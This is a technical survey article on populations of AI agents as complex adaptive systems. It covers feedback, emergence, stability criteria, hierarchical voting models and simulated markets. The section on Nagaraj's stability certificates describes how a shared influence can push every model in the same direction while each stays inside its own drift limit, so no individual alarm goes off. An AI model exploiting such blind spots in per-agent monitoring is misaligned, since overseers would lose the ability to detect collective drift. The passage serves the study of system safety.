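# Populations of AI agents as complex adaptive systems

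## Complex adaptive systems and populations of AI agents

An AI agent is a program that observes its surroundings, then chooses and carries out actions to achieve a goal. The definition covers both a program that regulates a heating system and one that trades shares in fractions of a second. Today the term usually refers to a language model agent, in which a large language model (a program trained on vast amounts of text to produce text) chooses the actions. Such an agent commonly has a memory that lasts beyond a single exchange and tools for acting, such as a web browser or a trading account.

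Agents form a population when the actions of one change what the others observe. They can influence each other directly, by sending messages, or indirectly, through a shared environment. In a market, for example, one agent's purchase pushes up the price, and the other agents react to the new price. A thousand copies of one model that answer a thousand unconnected customers do not form a population in this sense, even if their answers are similar.

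Tests of single agents are a poor guide to how a population will behave. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, found that interaction among language models could amplify a single model's bias, create a bias it lacked, or reverse the preference it had alone. According to NERDS, a research group involved in the work, populations running the same model on the same task can reach opposite outcomes solely because they differ in size. To describe such results, researchers have turned to systems theory, especially its concept of a complex adaptive system.

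### The basic vocabulary

A complex adaptive system consists of many interacting parts that change their behaviour in response to one another. The computer scientist John Holland, who did much to establish the idea, listed four features of such systems in *Studying Complex Adaptive Systems* (Holland, 2006), and a market of trading programs has all of them. The agents send and receive signals simultaneously. They act conditionally, for example by selling if the price falls below some level. They combine old routines to deal with new situations, so no one has to write a separate rule for each. They also change over time, mostly in ways that improve their performance. This last feature makes the system hard to analyse, because each agent's adaptation alters the conditions to which the others have adapted. Holland therefore argued that adding up the behaviour of the parts is not enough, and that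 one has to study their interactions as well.

It is not obvious that language model agents adapt in Holland's sense, because a model's weights usually stay fixed while the agent works. But the text the model receives does change, as it gets messages from other agents and notes from its own past. An agent that reads how it lost money yesterday may trade differently today, even though the model is the same. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a report by more than forty researchers for the Cooperative AI Foundation, treats a population of agents as a nonlinear dynamical system, meaning a set of equations that govern how certain variables change over time. The variables are the agents' actions and the state of their environment, plus their strategies if the agents adapt. Under this framing, a language model agent with a memory is adaptive if the memory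 is counted among the variables.

*Emergence* occurs when interaction between agents produces a population-level pattern that is absent from agents studied alone. In experiments by Flint and colleagues, for example, a bias appeared only when language models talked to one another. Hammond and colleagues distinguish emergence from accumulation. The total volume of trade on a market is accumulation because it is the sum of individual trades.

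*Self-organisation* is order that arises from local interactions without a central controller. For example, agents self-organise if they talk only in pairs but end up using the same word for the same object. Garcia and colleagues observed AI agents coordinating spontaneously in groups larger than humans can manage informally, according to the Association for Psychological Science's summary of a 2026 talk on the research.

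In a *nonlinear interaction*, the effect is not proportional to the cause. An order to sell ten shares may barely move the price, while an order to sell a hundred uses up all the offers to buy near that price and triggers other programs' selling rules.

*Feedback* occurs when the output of a system becomes part of its input. Positive feedback makes a change cause more of itself: traders buy because the price is rising, and it rises further. Negative feedback counteracts the change: a high price deters buyers, and it falls back. A small piece of arithmetic shows how much depends on the strength of the loop. Let *g* be the gap between an asset's market price and its fundamental value (what the asset is worth on its expected future payments). Suppose that in each round the agents' trades remove a fraction *c* of the gap:

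*g*(next round) = (1 − *c*) × *g*(this round)

With *c* = 0.5, a gap of 10 shrinks to 5 and then to 2.5. With *c* = −0.5, the agents chase the trend, and the gap grows from 10 to 15 to 22.5. With *c* = 2.5, the feedback is negative, but the market is still unstable because the agents overcorrect so much that the gap goes from 10 to −15 to 22.5.

The values *c* = 0 and *c* = 2 are *bifurcations*, points at which a small change in a parameter alters the long-run behaviour of a system. Here, crossing either value changes whether the price settles. In a more complex market, where agents run out of money or become more cautious, the growing swings might settle into a regular cycle. A *phase transition* is an abrupt change in collective behaviour when some quantity passes a threshold. For example, agents discussing a question may hold mixed views while they give little weight to each other's messages,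 then abruptly reach near unanimity once that weight passes a certain point. Hammond and colleagues state that a phase transition corresponds formally to a bifurcation, which creates or destroys the states towards which a system tends. They cite work by Leonardos and Piliouras on games in which changing how often learning agents try unfamiliar actions can alter the number and stability of equilibria.

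*Dynamic equilibrium* is a state in which totals stay roughly steady while individual agents keep changing. A price can stay near one level for weeks while traders switch between buying and selling. The classic example is the El Farol problem, a puzzle about attendance at a bar. Holland thought that agents that keep revising their rules rarely reach equilibrium, and that steady states are short-lived at best.

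Feedback matters most for safety among these ideas. The standard example in Hammond and colleagues is the flash crash of May 2010, in which trading algorithms helped drive a sudden collapse of US share prices. They note that feedback also drives arms races and ecological disasters, but flash crashes happen much faster. Competition rewards agents that act much faster than their human overseers, so people have little time to stop a runaway feedback loop. Another danger is correlated behaviour, in which agents tend to deviate in the same direction at the same time, so their errors do not cancel out. For example, trading programs with similar strategies and signals may all sell at once. Hammond and colleagues worry that this could get much worse if a handful of language models make the decisions for a vast number of seemingly different agents.

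### Hierarchy and nearly decomposable systems

*The Architecture of Complexity* (Simon, 1962) defines a hierarchy as any system made up of subsystems, which are themselves made up of smaller subsystems, down to some lowest level. This is broader than the everyday sense of a chain of authority between bosses and subordinates, which Simon called a "formal hierarchy". He proposed finding the levels of a social system by charting who interacts with whom rather than who lives near whom. This method suits AI agents well, since their physical location matters little and their messages leave a record.

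Simon used a parable to explain why hierarchies are common. Two watchmakers, Tempus and Hora, build watches of about 1,000 parts, and phone calls keep interrupting them. Tempus has to start again from single parts after every interruption. Hora builds stable units of ten parts and joins ten of these into larger units, so he loses only a little work each time. Simon estimated that if the chance of an interruption is one in a hundred for each part added, Tempus needs about four thousand times as long per watch as Hora. He argued that most complex things that exist will be built from stable units, as Hora's watches are, because they had time to form.

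The more useful idea for agent populations is the *nearly decomposable system*, which has strong ties within groups and weak ones between them. Simon's example is a building with perfectly insulated outer walls. Good insulation separates the rooms, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. If every cubicle starts at a different temperature, each room reaches an even temperature within a few hours. The rooms still differ from one another, so one thermometer per room is enough to describe the building. After a few days the whole building is at the same temperature. Each group in such a system behaves almost independently of the others in the short run, and depends only on their aggregate behavior in the long run.

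Suppose that agents work in ten teams, with constant messages inside each team and one daily summary between teams. An observer could study one team's behaviour over an hour without considering the other nine, and could follow the whole population over a month from the summaries. Whether real populations have this structure has to be measured. Simon noted an exception in the economy, where consumption has strong links to most other sectors. A market price similarly links trading agents, since they all react to it at once. Sharing a language model also makes teams less independent, because they can make the same mistake on the same day without ever exchanging a message.

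Opinions differ on how widely Simon's view applies. Levin's *The Architect of Complexity* counts Simon's paper among the foundations of the field because it brings together complexity, hierarchy, modularity and near-decomposability. *Simon on complexity* (2013) objects that Simon never adopted the guiding assumptions of complex adaptive systems theory and still relied on hierarchy and near-decomposability in 1996. The objection is persuasive for agents that learn, because learning can change the boundaries between groups. Some studies of AI agents also use "hierarchy" more narrowly, to mean a lasting asymmetry in who influences whom, which is closer to Simon's formal hierarchy.

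### Where the framework came from and who uses it now

Feedback entered the study of living and social systems largely through cybernetics, the science of control and communication in animals and machines that Norbert Wiener named in the 1940s. Simon drew on cybernetics but thought it was perhaps more a point of view than a theory. The sociologist Walter Buckley coined the term "complex adaptive system" in 1968, but research on the idea came to be centred mainly at the Santa Fe Institute in New Mexico, a private research centre founded in 1984, according to the Exploratorium's *Santa Fe Institute*. According to Arthur, Beinhocker and Stanger's *Complexity Economics*, the physicists Philip Anderson and David Pines and the economist Kenneth Arrow organised a conference there in September 1987 on the economy as an evolving complex system. The conference led to the institute's first research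 programme.

Holland, who had founded the field of genetic algorithms (programs that improve solutions by variation, recombination and selection), became one of the institute's leading theorists. In a paper for the institute, Holland (1993) grouped economies, ecosystems, immune systems and the central nervous system together as systems in which many diverse agents learn as they interact.

Researchers have only recently applied the theory of complex adaptive systems to language model agents. In *Generative AI collective behavior needs an interactionist paradigm*, Ferrarotti, Campedelli and colleagues (2026) argue that the collective behaviour of these agents is essential to study. Their group includes researchers from Google DeepMind, MIT and the University of Chicago. *Mathematical foundations for AI agents in complex environments*, an American Institute of Mathematics workshop in autumn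 2026, started from the complaint that developers optimise models on isolated, static benchmarks and ignore the ecosystems in which the models will operate. In *Foundations of Agentic Systems Theory (FAST)*, a workshop at the machine learning conference NeurIPS in 2026, Miehling, Reinecke and colleagues ask which mechanisms of emergence known from other systems carry over to language model agents, and which properties of the models help or block them. Applying the theory depends on the answer, because an ant colony and a set of chatbots may both show feedback but have nothing else of interest in common. Some researchers also dispute whether current language model systems are truly multi-agent.

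### Types of emergence

The term "emergence" covers phenomena as different as the working of a clock and the origin of life. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025), a study from the Fraunhofer institute FOKUS in Berlin, sorts these cases using a scheme from the computer scientist Jochen Fromm's *Types and Forms of Emergence* (2005). Fromm classified emergence by the feedback involved, particularly by whether the whole influences its parts in turn.

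| Type | Feedback from the whole to the parts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| I. Nominal | None | A clock, or software in which every component has a fixed role |
| IIa. Weak, stable | A simple loop that settles | A price that balances supply and demand |
| IIb. Weak, unstable | A simple loop that runs away | Language models that train on one another's uncorrected errors |
| III. Multiple | Several loops, positive and negative | Speculative bubbles that swell and burst |
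| IV. Strong | Many loops across several systems | The origin of life or of culture |

Darius and colleagues look for risks mainly in types II and III, and see no current example of strong emergence among AI agents. In their example of unstable weak emergence, programs collect text from the web for training without checking it. Models learn from the errors of earlier models and publish more errors, so both the web and the models get worse. If people correct the text before training, the same loop can stay stable. It is uncertain how serious the unstable version is. Hammond and colleagues mention early findings that fears about training on machine-made data may be overblown.

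Darius and colleagues' example of multiple emergence is the echo chamber, a group whose members confirm one another's views and shut out correction. AI agents can form echo chambers too. Darius and colleagues report a simulation by Larooij and Törnberg of a minimal social network in which every user was an AI agent, and rival echo chambers formed even though no algorithm recommended posts. Strictly, multiple emergence also requires a slower, corrective loop alongside the runaway loop inside such a group. Markets have both loops, as Fromm describes: rising prices draw in imitators, who push prices up further until they are high enough to scare off buyers, and the result is a turbulent series of bubbles of all sizes.

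Accounts conflict on what makes weak emergence stable. Fromm holds that negative feedback gives stable patterns and positive feedback unstable ones. Darius and colleagues write that stability usually needs both kinds of feedback, and that a loop with only one is unstable. *Classifying Emergence in Robot Swarms* (2025) adopts neither rule. It defines weak emergence by whether each robot's change of state depends on the states of the others, and allows that the outcome may be stable or unstable with either kind of feedback. The price gap calculation supports this more cautious view. In it, purely negative feedback settled the price when the correction was moderate but caused growing swings when the correction was too strong. A corrective mechanism in a population of agents therefore does not prove that the population is stable, because stability also depends on how strongly the agents react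 and how late.

The types also differ in how predictable they are. Weak emergence follows from the agents' rules, but Fromm, drawing on the philosopher Mark Bedau, holds that it can be derived only by running a simulation. He regards multiple emergence as chaotic or unpredictable. If he is right, researchers would still have to watch the population even if they knew everything about each agent.

### Instability and innovation

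Two recurring questions in research are when agent populations become unstable and when they innovate. In an unstable population, prices may crash, errors may spread or opinions may swing from one extreme to the other. A population innovates when it produces a lasting convention, strategy or division of labour that no designer put there. Instability and innovation may be hard to separate, since the positive feedback that spreads a mistake can also spread a good idea. Holland thought that all complex adaptive systems seem to evolve in an open-ended way, with ever more diverse interactions, but in 2006 he knew of no computer model that did so.

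Mathematical models can locate a threshold exactly, but only for agents much simpler than a language model. Simulations with simple programs show what a given set of rules can produce, or in Holland's words, "possibilities not actualities". Controlled experiments with language model agents can identify causes by varying one factor at a time, such as group size, though most use small, artificial tasks. Long-running simulated societies give agents time to develop roles and customs, but so much changes at once that causes are hard to identify. Observation of deployed systems, from automated markets to social networks of agents, captures unexpected behavior with real consequences, but researchers cannot rerun events with one factor changed.

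## Mathematical models of stability, cycles and hierarchy

The price-gap calculation described a whole market with one number, the fraction of the gap that trading removes each round. Describing a population of distinct agents takes a table of numbers, one for each agent's effect on each other agent. In 1972 the ecologist Robert May studied how stability changes as such a table grows, with species in place of agents. He concluded that ecosystems with more species should be less stable, although many ecologists believed they were more stable. *Will a Large Complex System be Stable? Revisited* (Thorne, 2026) recounts the debate that followed, which has lasted more than fifty years.

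### May's stability criterion

Suppose *n* agents are at an equilibrium and something disturbs them slightly. Let *x*ᵢ be the deviation of agent *i*'s activity from its resting level, for example in orders placed per minute. In May's model,

rate of change of *x*ᵢ = −*d* × *x*ᵢ + the sum over all other agents *j* of *a*ᵢⱼ × *x*ⱼ

The first term is self-regulation: left alone, each agent returns to rest at rate *d*. The number *a*ᵢⱼ is the effect of agent *j* on agent *i*. May filled in these effects at random. Each one is nonzero with probability *C*, and the nonzero ones have mean zero and standard deviation σ. When *n* is large, the disturbance almost certainly dies away if

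σ√(*nC*) < *d*

and almost certainly grows if the inequality points the other way. The square root appears because random influences partly cancel, so their combined size grows more slowly than their number.

The product *nC* is the average number of others that directly affect each agent. With *d* = 1 and σ = 0.5, the limit on *nC* is four, so if one pair in ten interacts, a population of 41 is too large to be stable. But if each agent keeps three partners however many agents join, *nC* does not grow, and size alone does not make the population unstable. Grouping can also improve stability. May noted that a random community of twelve species with 15% of the possible links was almost never stable, while the same species arranged in three separate blocks of four were stable 35% of the time. The blocks are an extreme case of Simon's nearly decomposable system, with the weak ties between groups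 removed.

The assumption of randomness drew the most criticism. In *Stability criteria for complex ecosystems*, Allesina and Tang (2012) kept the interaction strengths but changed how they were paired. In a predator–prey pair, the two effects have opposite signs. Among AI agents, a writer and a reviewer might form such a pair, because more drafts produce more reviews and more reviews hold back drafts. With the numbers above, a population of such pairs loses stability only at 303 members. If both effects in each pair have the same sign, so that partners either reinforce or suppress each other, the limit falls to 15.

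Thorne helps explain why by splitting the effects within a pair into a balanced exchange, in which one side gains what the other loses, and a leftover imbalance. The balanced part, however strong, adds nothing to the total size of a disturbance (measured as the sum of squares). A system is therefore stable if its imbalances are too weak to overcome the weakest self-regulation. Thorne concludes that the useful question is which structures let a system stay stable as it grows. But realistic structure can make a system less stable. When Allesina and Tang arranged their predator–prey pairs to resemble real food webs, the largest stable system shrank from 314 species to 298 under one standard food-web model and 149 under another.

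May's equation also holds only near a known equilibrium. It does not determine how many equilibria exist or whether the system returns to equilibrium after a large shock, as *May-Wigner transition in large random dynamical systems* (2017) notes. *Counting equilibria of large complex systems by instability index* (Ben Arous, Fyodorov and Khoruzhenko, 2020) studies a nonlinear version. As interactions strengthen, a single stable equilibrium abruptly gives way to exponentially many equilibria, typically all unstable unless the system's parts all move uphill on one shared landscape.

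### Agents that learn

Agents that learn change how they respond to one another, unlike the species in May's model. Sanders, Galla and Farmer (2016), in *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players*, simulated players who repeatedly played a game with random payoffs. Each player kept a running score for every action, gradually forgot old results, and favoured the actions with high scores. Players settled on one set of strategies if they forgot quickly or favoured high scores only weakly. When players had long memories, their strategies often varied chaotically if their interests were opposed, but settled into one of several possible outcomes if they had common interests. The range of settings that reliably led to a single outcome shrank towards zero as the number of players grew.

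That result assumes that every player's payoff depends on what all the others do. *On the Stability of Learning in Network Games with Many Players* (Hussain, Leonte and colleagues, 2024) studies agents that play only against their neighbours in a network. It proves that learning settles if each agent's exploration rate (how readily it tries actions that look inferior) exceeds the number of its neighbours times the largest change that one neighbour can make to its reward. If that change is 1, a rate above 2 is enough for agents in a ring, however many there are. For a hundred agents who all play one another, the guarantee requires a rate above 99. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so agents that explore less may still settle. The drawback of more exploration is that agents give less weight to reward when they choose actions.

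Densely connected populations can be more stable than sparse ones. *Joint Lyapunov Certificates for K-Agent Generative AI Governance* (Nagaraj, 2026) describes several generative AI models that keep adapting inside one institution, such as a bank. Each corrects itself at a fixed rate and also compensates for the others' deviations from a shared target. With five models and a self-correction rate of 0.1, the system tolerates a coupling strength of 0.40 if every model responds to every other, 0.124 if they form a ring, and only 0.10 if four of them are connected to a central hub. Hussain and colleagues find a different ordering because the effects of extra neighbours add up in their network games, whereas Nagaraj holds the total influence on each model constant, so extra neighbours dilute one another's effects. In the star, the hub and the outer models respond to each other's deviations at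 full strength and push one another apart.

Nagaraj also shows that every model can stay within its own permitted drift while the group exceeds its joint limit. Each model's permitted drift has to allow for noise, so a shared influence can push all the models in the same direction, within that allowance, without setting off any individual alarm.

### A crowd that votes on its own rules

*The Phases of Hierarchy* (McCaul, 2026) models agents that affect each other only indirectly. They judge an outcome, their majority verdict resets the rules, and the rules produce the next outcome. McCaul intends the model for electorates, markets and institutions, but it would also fit a set of AI agents that works to a shared output target and votes on whether to move it.

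Let θ be the target and *x* the actual output, both measured from some normal level. A target stays in force for a period *T*, during which output drifts towards *s*θ. The drift has a time scale τ, so a fraction *r* = e^(−*T*/τ) of the old gap is left at the end:

*x*(new) = *r* × *x*(old) + (1 − *r*) × *s*θ

The agents then compare the output with what they expected, *b*θ, where *b* is larger than *s*, so the system always delivers less of a change than they expect. The mismatch is

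*e* = *x*(new) − *b*θ

Each agent votes "up" with probability 1/(1 + e^(−2β*e*)). At zero mismatch that is a coin toss, and a larger β makes an agent more sensitive to small mismatches. The majority moves the target up or down by a step α. Averaged over the luck of the vote,

θ(new) = θ(old) + α × *R*(*e*)

where *R* is the probability of an "up" majority minus the probability of a "down" majority. For small mismatches the average change in the target is proportional to *e*, and the constant of proportionality is the loop gain. For *N* agents that vote independently,

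*K*_N ≈ αβ√(2*N*/π)

The gain grows with the crowd because a majority vote gives the direction of the mismatch but not its size. When the mismatch is tiny, a small crowd is almost as likely to vote one way as the other, so its steps largely cancel over time. A large crowd detects the same mismatch reliably and takes nearly the full step in the same direction every time. The same mathematics underlies the Condorcet jury theorem, which says that the majority in a group of independent voters, each slightly better than chance, is right more often as the group grows. In McCaul's loop, greater accuracy comes with a stronger reaction to small errors.

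The system settles only if the gain stays below

*K*_c = 2(1 + *r*) / [(1 + *r*)*b* − (1 − *r*)*s*]

With *b* = 1, *s* = 0.5 and *T* = τ, *r* ≈ 0.37 and *K*_c ≈ 2.60. At this gain, the target can keep flipping between +1 and −1. Output follows only part of the way and ends each positive period at 0.23, which is 0.77 short of the target. The vote must change the target by 2 to flip it again, and a gain of 2/0.77 ≈ 2.60 turns the shortfall into exactly that change. At lower gains each reversal is smaller than the last, while at higher gains small reversals grow until the limit on step size stops them, and the target then alternates between a high and a low value indefinitely. The same kind of overcorrection made the price gap swing when *c* exceeded 2.

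With αβ = 0.3, the gain reaches 2.60 at about 118 agents. The table lists the gain alongside the accuracy of the majority on a question that each agent answers correctly 55% of the time.

| Agents | Majority is right | Loop gain | Long-run behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 63% | 0.8 | Settles |
| 51 | 76% | 1.7 | Settles |
| 201 | 92% | 3.4 | Two-step cycle |
| 401 | 98% | 4.8 | Two-step cycle |

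The cycle is less dramatic than McCaul's name for it, the "ultraepistemic catastrophe". The target never swings by more than one step α, and just past the threshold the swings are small. A longer period between votes raises the threshold because output has more time to catch up. Doubling *T* raises it to about 182 agents.

These figures describe the average vote. A single majority vote always moves the target by a full step, so one real population would never come completely to rest. McCaul's simulation averaged several separate votes, each by its own *N* agents, before moving the target. With many votes per round, the cycle began where the formula predicts, though its onset was blurred. When votes are averaged this way, the gain depends on the size of each voting group, not on the total population. In the worked example, the system would be stable with fifty panels of 101 agents whose verdicts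 are averaged, but far past the threshold with all 5,050 agents in a single vote. If agents reported proportional judgements and the system averaged them, the gain would not grow with the population, so the instability requires yes-or-no decisions as well as large groups.

### How many layers

McCaul's other remedy is hierarchy, whose effect depends on what each layer does. One option is to vote in stages, with small groups electing a verdict, groups of groups voting on those verdicts, and so on. When the groups are large, each added stage cuts the gain to about 80% of its previous value, because a group passes on only the winning verdict and not the margin. In the example, the critical population would rise from 118 to about 185 with two stages and 291 with three. But every group needs at least three members, which limits how many stages a population can have. Even with groups of three throughout,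 the gain keeps growing with *N*, so voting in stages raises the critical population but does not eliminate the cycle.

The other kind of layer takes no new vote. It passes on a weakened version of the signal from below, as a cautious manager might act on only part of each recommendation. If every such layer transmits a fraction *a*, the gain after *L* layers, counting the vote as the first, is

*K*_N × *a*^(*L* − 1)

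The gain grows only as the square root of the population *N*, and each layer divides it by a constant, so the number of layers needed rises with log *N*. In the worked example, where *a* = 0.8, 1,000 agents need six layers, 10,000 need eleven and 100,000 need seventeen. Organisational economists had already derived logarithmic depth from limits on how much information one person can process, whereas McCaul derives it from stability alone.

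The weakening that prevents overcorrection also weakens corrections that the system needs. After eleven layers at *a* = 0.8, about a tenth of the original signal is left. Delay also increases with the number of layers. If each layer takes one voting period to pass on a verdict, a signal from the bottom of an eleven-layer system takes at least eleven periods to reach the top, however strong it is. McCaul therefore distinguishes three phases. With too few layers the system cycles, and with too many it is inertial, meaning stable but too slow or too weak to respond. Between them is a modular phase that is both stable and responsive. In his example, with 301 agents and a deadline of four periods, only three or four layers work.

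The middle phase may not exist. In the worked example with the same deadline, a signal can cross at most four layers in time, and four layers stabilise at most about 450 agents. No number of layers can stabilise a larger population unless something else changes, such as the speed of the layers or the way votes are combined.

McCaul's map also relies on inconsistent assumptions, because the stability test assumes that signals cross the layers instantly while the deadline test assumes that they take time. He treats delay inside the loop separately, in a somewhat different model with 10,000 agents. In that model, nine layers were enough to make disturbances die away, and adding more did not bring the instability back. This result is encouraging, but it covers only one set of parameters, and delay in a feedback loop can easily cause oscillations of its own.

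### Populations that grow and shrink

May and McCaul both take the number of agents as given. Software makes it easy to start and stop agents, so the number can itself respond to conditions. Garnier (2026), in *Agentic Hives*, borrows from the economics of growth to model this. Agents belong to families, such as perception, reasoning and generation, and an orchestrator divides computing resources among them. If *N*ⱼ is the size of family *j*, then

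rate of change of *N*ⱼ = *V*ⱼ × *N*ⱼ

where *V*ⱼ is the value that one more agent in the family would add, minus the cost *c*ⱼ of running it. Families grow while an extra agent is worth more than it costs, and shrink when it is worth less. At an equilibrium three things hold. The orchestrator has divided the resources as well as possible. *V*ⱼ is zero for every family that exists, and zero or negative for every family that does not. And the total running cost is within a budget *B*.

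Garnier's first theorem is that such an equilibrium always exists. The proof moves the population slightly in its direction of growth and, if that takes it outside the budget, moves it back to the nearest point within the budget. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees a population that this procedure leaves unchanged. The proof then concludes that growth must be zero there. That does not follow when the budget is fully used, because the move back may exactly cancel nonzero growth.

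An example with a single family shows the gap. With logarithmic utility and suitable numbers, Garnier's formula becomes *V* = 0.7/*N* − 1, which is zero at *N* = 0.7. (Populations here are continuous quantities, so fractions are allowed.) If each unit costs 1 and the budget is 0.5, the population cannot reach that size. At *N* = 0.5 the budget is used up but *V* is still 0.4, so the growth equation takes the population over budget. At any smaller size *V* is larger still. No population meets all three conditions, so the theorem as stated is false. The natural repair is to add a price for the budget itself, so that a population that uses the whole budget counts as balanced when every family yields the same surplus per unit of cost. This case matters in practice because operators who pay for computing will often run as many agents as they can afford.

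Garnier traces multiple equilibria to increasing returns within a family, combined with families that help each other. The idea is sound. Suppose an extra agent in a family of *N* agents is worth 3√*N* and costs 6. Below four agents, each costs more than it adds, and the family dies out. Above four, the family grows until it reaches the limit of the budget. The final population therefore depends on the initial one. But Garnier's numerical examples do not support the claim. They use logarithmic utility, which reduces the formula for *V*ⱼ to *w*ⱼηⱼ/*N*ⱼ − *c*ⱼ, where *w*ⱼ is the weight on the family's output and ηⱼ its returns to scale. This expression does not depend on the other families, and it gives each family exactly one equilibrium size, so the published equations cannot produce the two equilibria or the cycles that Garnier reports. In another example, with five families, the final population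 costs 31.5, which exceeds the budget of 30.

More fundamentally, Garnier's prediction of cycles conflicts with the rest of the model. Garnier expects cycles when one family helps a second that hinders the first, as prey feed the predators that reduce their numbers. Such a loop makes the populations oscillate, but in Garnier's construction each family's diminishing returns always damp the oscillation. Garnier also proves that total welfare rises along every path until the population reaches equilibrium, which rules out cycles because a cycle would bring welfare back to its starting value. The proof works if *V*ⱼ measures what an agent adds to the whole system, including its effect on other families. Garnier defines it that way, but the explicit formula counts only the family's own output. Endless cycles therefore remain possible where the rules reward each family only for its own output and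 at least one family has strongly increasing returns. This claim is narrower than Garnier's, and perhaps more useful to someone designing such a system.

### Whether real agents meet the assumptions

A theorem of this kind shows that a behaviour is possible and gives conditions under which it must occur. McCaul proves that a crowd in his model can become more accurate and less stable at once, which is hard to see without the algebra. The proof cannot show that any actual group of agents behaves this way, and the mathematics does not establish his claim that the phases are universal.

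The assumption most likely to fail for AI agents is independent judgement, since many agents may run on the same language model and make correlated errors. The effect on stability depends on how the errors are correlated. McCaul considers the case in which all agents sometimes copy a single vote. If they do so half the time in the worked example, the majority can never be right more than 77.5% of the time, yet the gain still grows with the number of agents and the cycle begins at about 420 agents. If instead all agents misread the evidence by the same random amount in each round, adding agents does not average out the shared error, and the gain levels off. Whether it levels off below *K*_c depends on how much the shared error varies.

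Nagaraj openly acknowledges a similar gap between his equations and real language models. The equations pull each model's state towards zero, so the state can't sensibly represent the model's weights, because a language model with all its weights at zero would not work. He therefore treats the state as some summary of the model's behaviour, but leaves open whether any such summary follows the equations. He simulates the equations rather than a trained network.

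McCaul proposes a test that measures how strongly a population revises its rules in response to a small mismatch and how fast the outcome settles between revisions, then compares the gain with *K*_c. He suggests surveys of inflation expectations as a first case but leaves the work for later. AI agents should be easier to test than an electorate because an experimenter can show the same small mismatch to groups of 11, 101 and 1,001 agents and count the votes.

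## Simulated markets of simple adaptive programs

Every agent in McCaul's model votes by the same fixed rule. Starting around 1990, economists and physicists simulated populations in which each agent is a small program that has several rules of its own and follows whichever has worked best so far. A rule that works now may fail once enough other agents adopt it. These programs are far simpler than a language model, but a researcher can inspect every rule and rerun the same history with one setting changed.

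### The El Farol problem

In *Inductive Reasoning and Bounded Rationality*, the economist Brian Arthur (1994) imagined 100 people who each decide every week whether to go to El Farol, a bar in Santa Fe. The evening is pleasant if fewer than 60 turn up. They can't consult each other, and they know only the attendance in past weeks. Each person goes if they expect fewer than 60 people and stays home otherwise. A forecast that everyone shares will be wrong, because if all 100 expect a quiet night, they all go, and if they all expect a crowd, nobody goes.

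Arthur simulated this by giving each person a few simple forecasting rules at random. Suppose 35 people came last week. Someone using the rule "same as last week" predicts 35 and goes to the bar, while someone using "as far above 50 as last week was below it" predicts 65 and stays home. After each evening, everyone rescored their rules and then followed the one with the best record.

Average attendance always converged to 60. Of the forecasts that people acted on, about 60% were below 60 and 40% above, which is the mix that sends 60 people to the bar. But the rules behind those forecasts kept changing. Arthur compared the result to a forest that keeps its outline while individual trees come and go. Negative feedback maintains this dynamic equilibrium. If 70% of the rules in use predicted a crowd for some time, only about 30 people would come. Rules that predict around 30 would then have the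 best records, and more people would go. Nothing is random after the rules are first assigned, so the weekly changes in attendance come entirely from people reacting to one another.

Challet, Marsili and Ottino point out in *Shedding light on El Farol* that attendance can average 60 without any learning. If agents draw their rules evenly from all possible ones, about 60% of forecasts will be below 60. Learning does help when the rules are biased. In simulations of agents with short memories, average attendance stayed near the bar's capacity over a range of population sizes, although without learning half the population would have gone each week.

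Keeping attendance close to 60 every week is harder, because empty seats and surplus guests are both a waste. If 100 people each went with a probability of 60%, attendance would typically differ from 60 by about five. Challet and colleagues found that agents who remembered only the past two weeks could do worse than agents who chose at random.

### The minority game

Physicists reduced El Farol to a simpler game to study these fluctuations. In the version that Challet and Zhang introduced in *Emergence of Cooperation and Organization in an Evolutionary Game*, an odd number of players, *N*, choose between two sides in each round, and everyone on the less crowded side wins a point. The players know only which side won in each of the last *m* rounds. A strategy is a table that lists a choice for each of the 2^*m* possible histories, so with *m* = 3 it has eight rows. Each player receives a few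 random tables and uses whichever would have won most often so far.

Let σ² be the variance of the number of players on one side. A large variance means that the winning side is often much smaller than it could be, so the players win fewer points in total. If each of the *N* players chose a side by tossing a coin, σ²/*N* would be 0.25.

Savit, Manuca and Riolo, in *Adaptive Competition, Market Efficiency, Phase Transitions and Spin-Glasses*, simulated the game with 11 to 1,001 players who had two strategies each. They found that σ²/*N* depends almost entirely on the ratio 2^*m*/*N*, the number of histories that players can tell apart divided by the number of players. When this ratio is large, the players do about as well as if they tossed coins. As the ratio falls, the variance also falls, reaching a minimum near a ratio of 0.5. There the players coordinate better than chance, although each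 pursues only its own score. At still lower ratios, the variance rises steeply and soon far exceeds the coin-toss level.

The steep climb comes from crowding. The first time a particular history occurs, the players split about evenly. If side A wins, every strategy that recommends A after this history gains a point. The next time the history occurs, a player chooses B only if both of its strategies recommend B, so about a quarter of the players choose B. The other 75% choose A and lose. The strategies that recommend B then gain a point, which restores the balance, and the third split is close to even again. With 1,001 players, the crowded round puts about 750 on one side, some 250 more than an even split, whereas players choosing by coin toss would typically miss an even split by only 16. When there are many possible histories and few players, the players' strategies are too varied for most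 players to switch to the same side at once.

Challet and colleagues calculate that, for very large populations with two strategies per player, the phase transition occurs at exactly 2^*m*/*N* = 0.3374, or about 190 players with a memory of six rounds. Past results help predict the next winner above this ratio but not below it, where the players' competition has removed all of that information and the size of the swings depends on how the game started. Savit and colleagues still found less variance than under random choice just below the threshold, at a ratio of 0.32, with 101 players and a memory of five rounds.

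Savit and colleagues call the crowded phase an efficient market, because no player can win more than half the time. But the players can do worst as a group in this phase, so an unpredictable market does not necessarily serve its participants well.

The players in these simulations never invent new strategies. Savit and colleagues expected that some kinds of evolution would remove the crowded phase, and *Evolution in Minority Games I. Games with a Fixed Strategy Space* confirms that evolution changes the results substantially. Challet and Zhang had already tried regularly replacing the worst player with a copy of the best. When each copy could receive one new strategy, the swings shrank over time. When the copies were exact, the population filled with clones of a successful player, and the waste was very large. The clones failed because their behaviour was correlated, not because they lacked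 individual skill, so populations of AI agents that all run on the best available model could fail the same way.

### The Santa Fe artificial stock market

*Asset Pricing Under Endogenous Expectations in an Artificial Stock Market* (Arthur, Holland and colleagues, 1996) simulates a market with a price, which neither of these games has. Its 25 traders divide their money between a safe asset with fixed interest and a share with a randomly varying dividend. They want more shares if they forecast a higher return, and fewer if their forecasts have been unreliable. Each period, the program finds the price at which total demand equals the number of shares.

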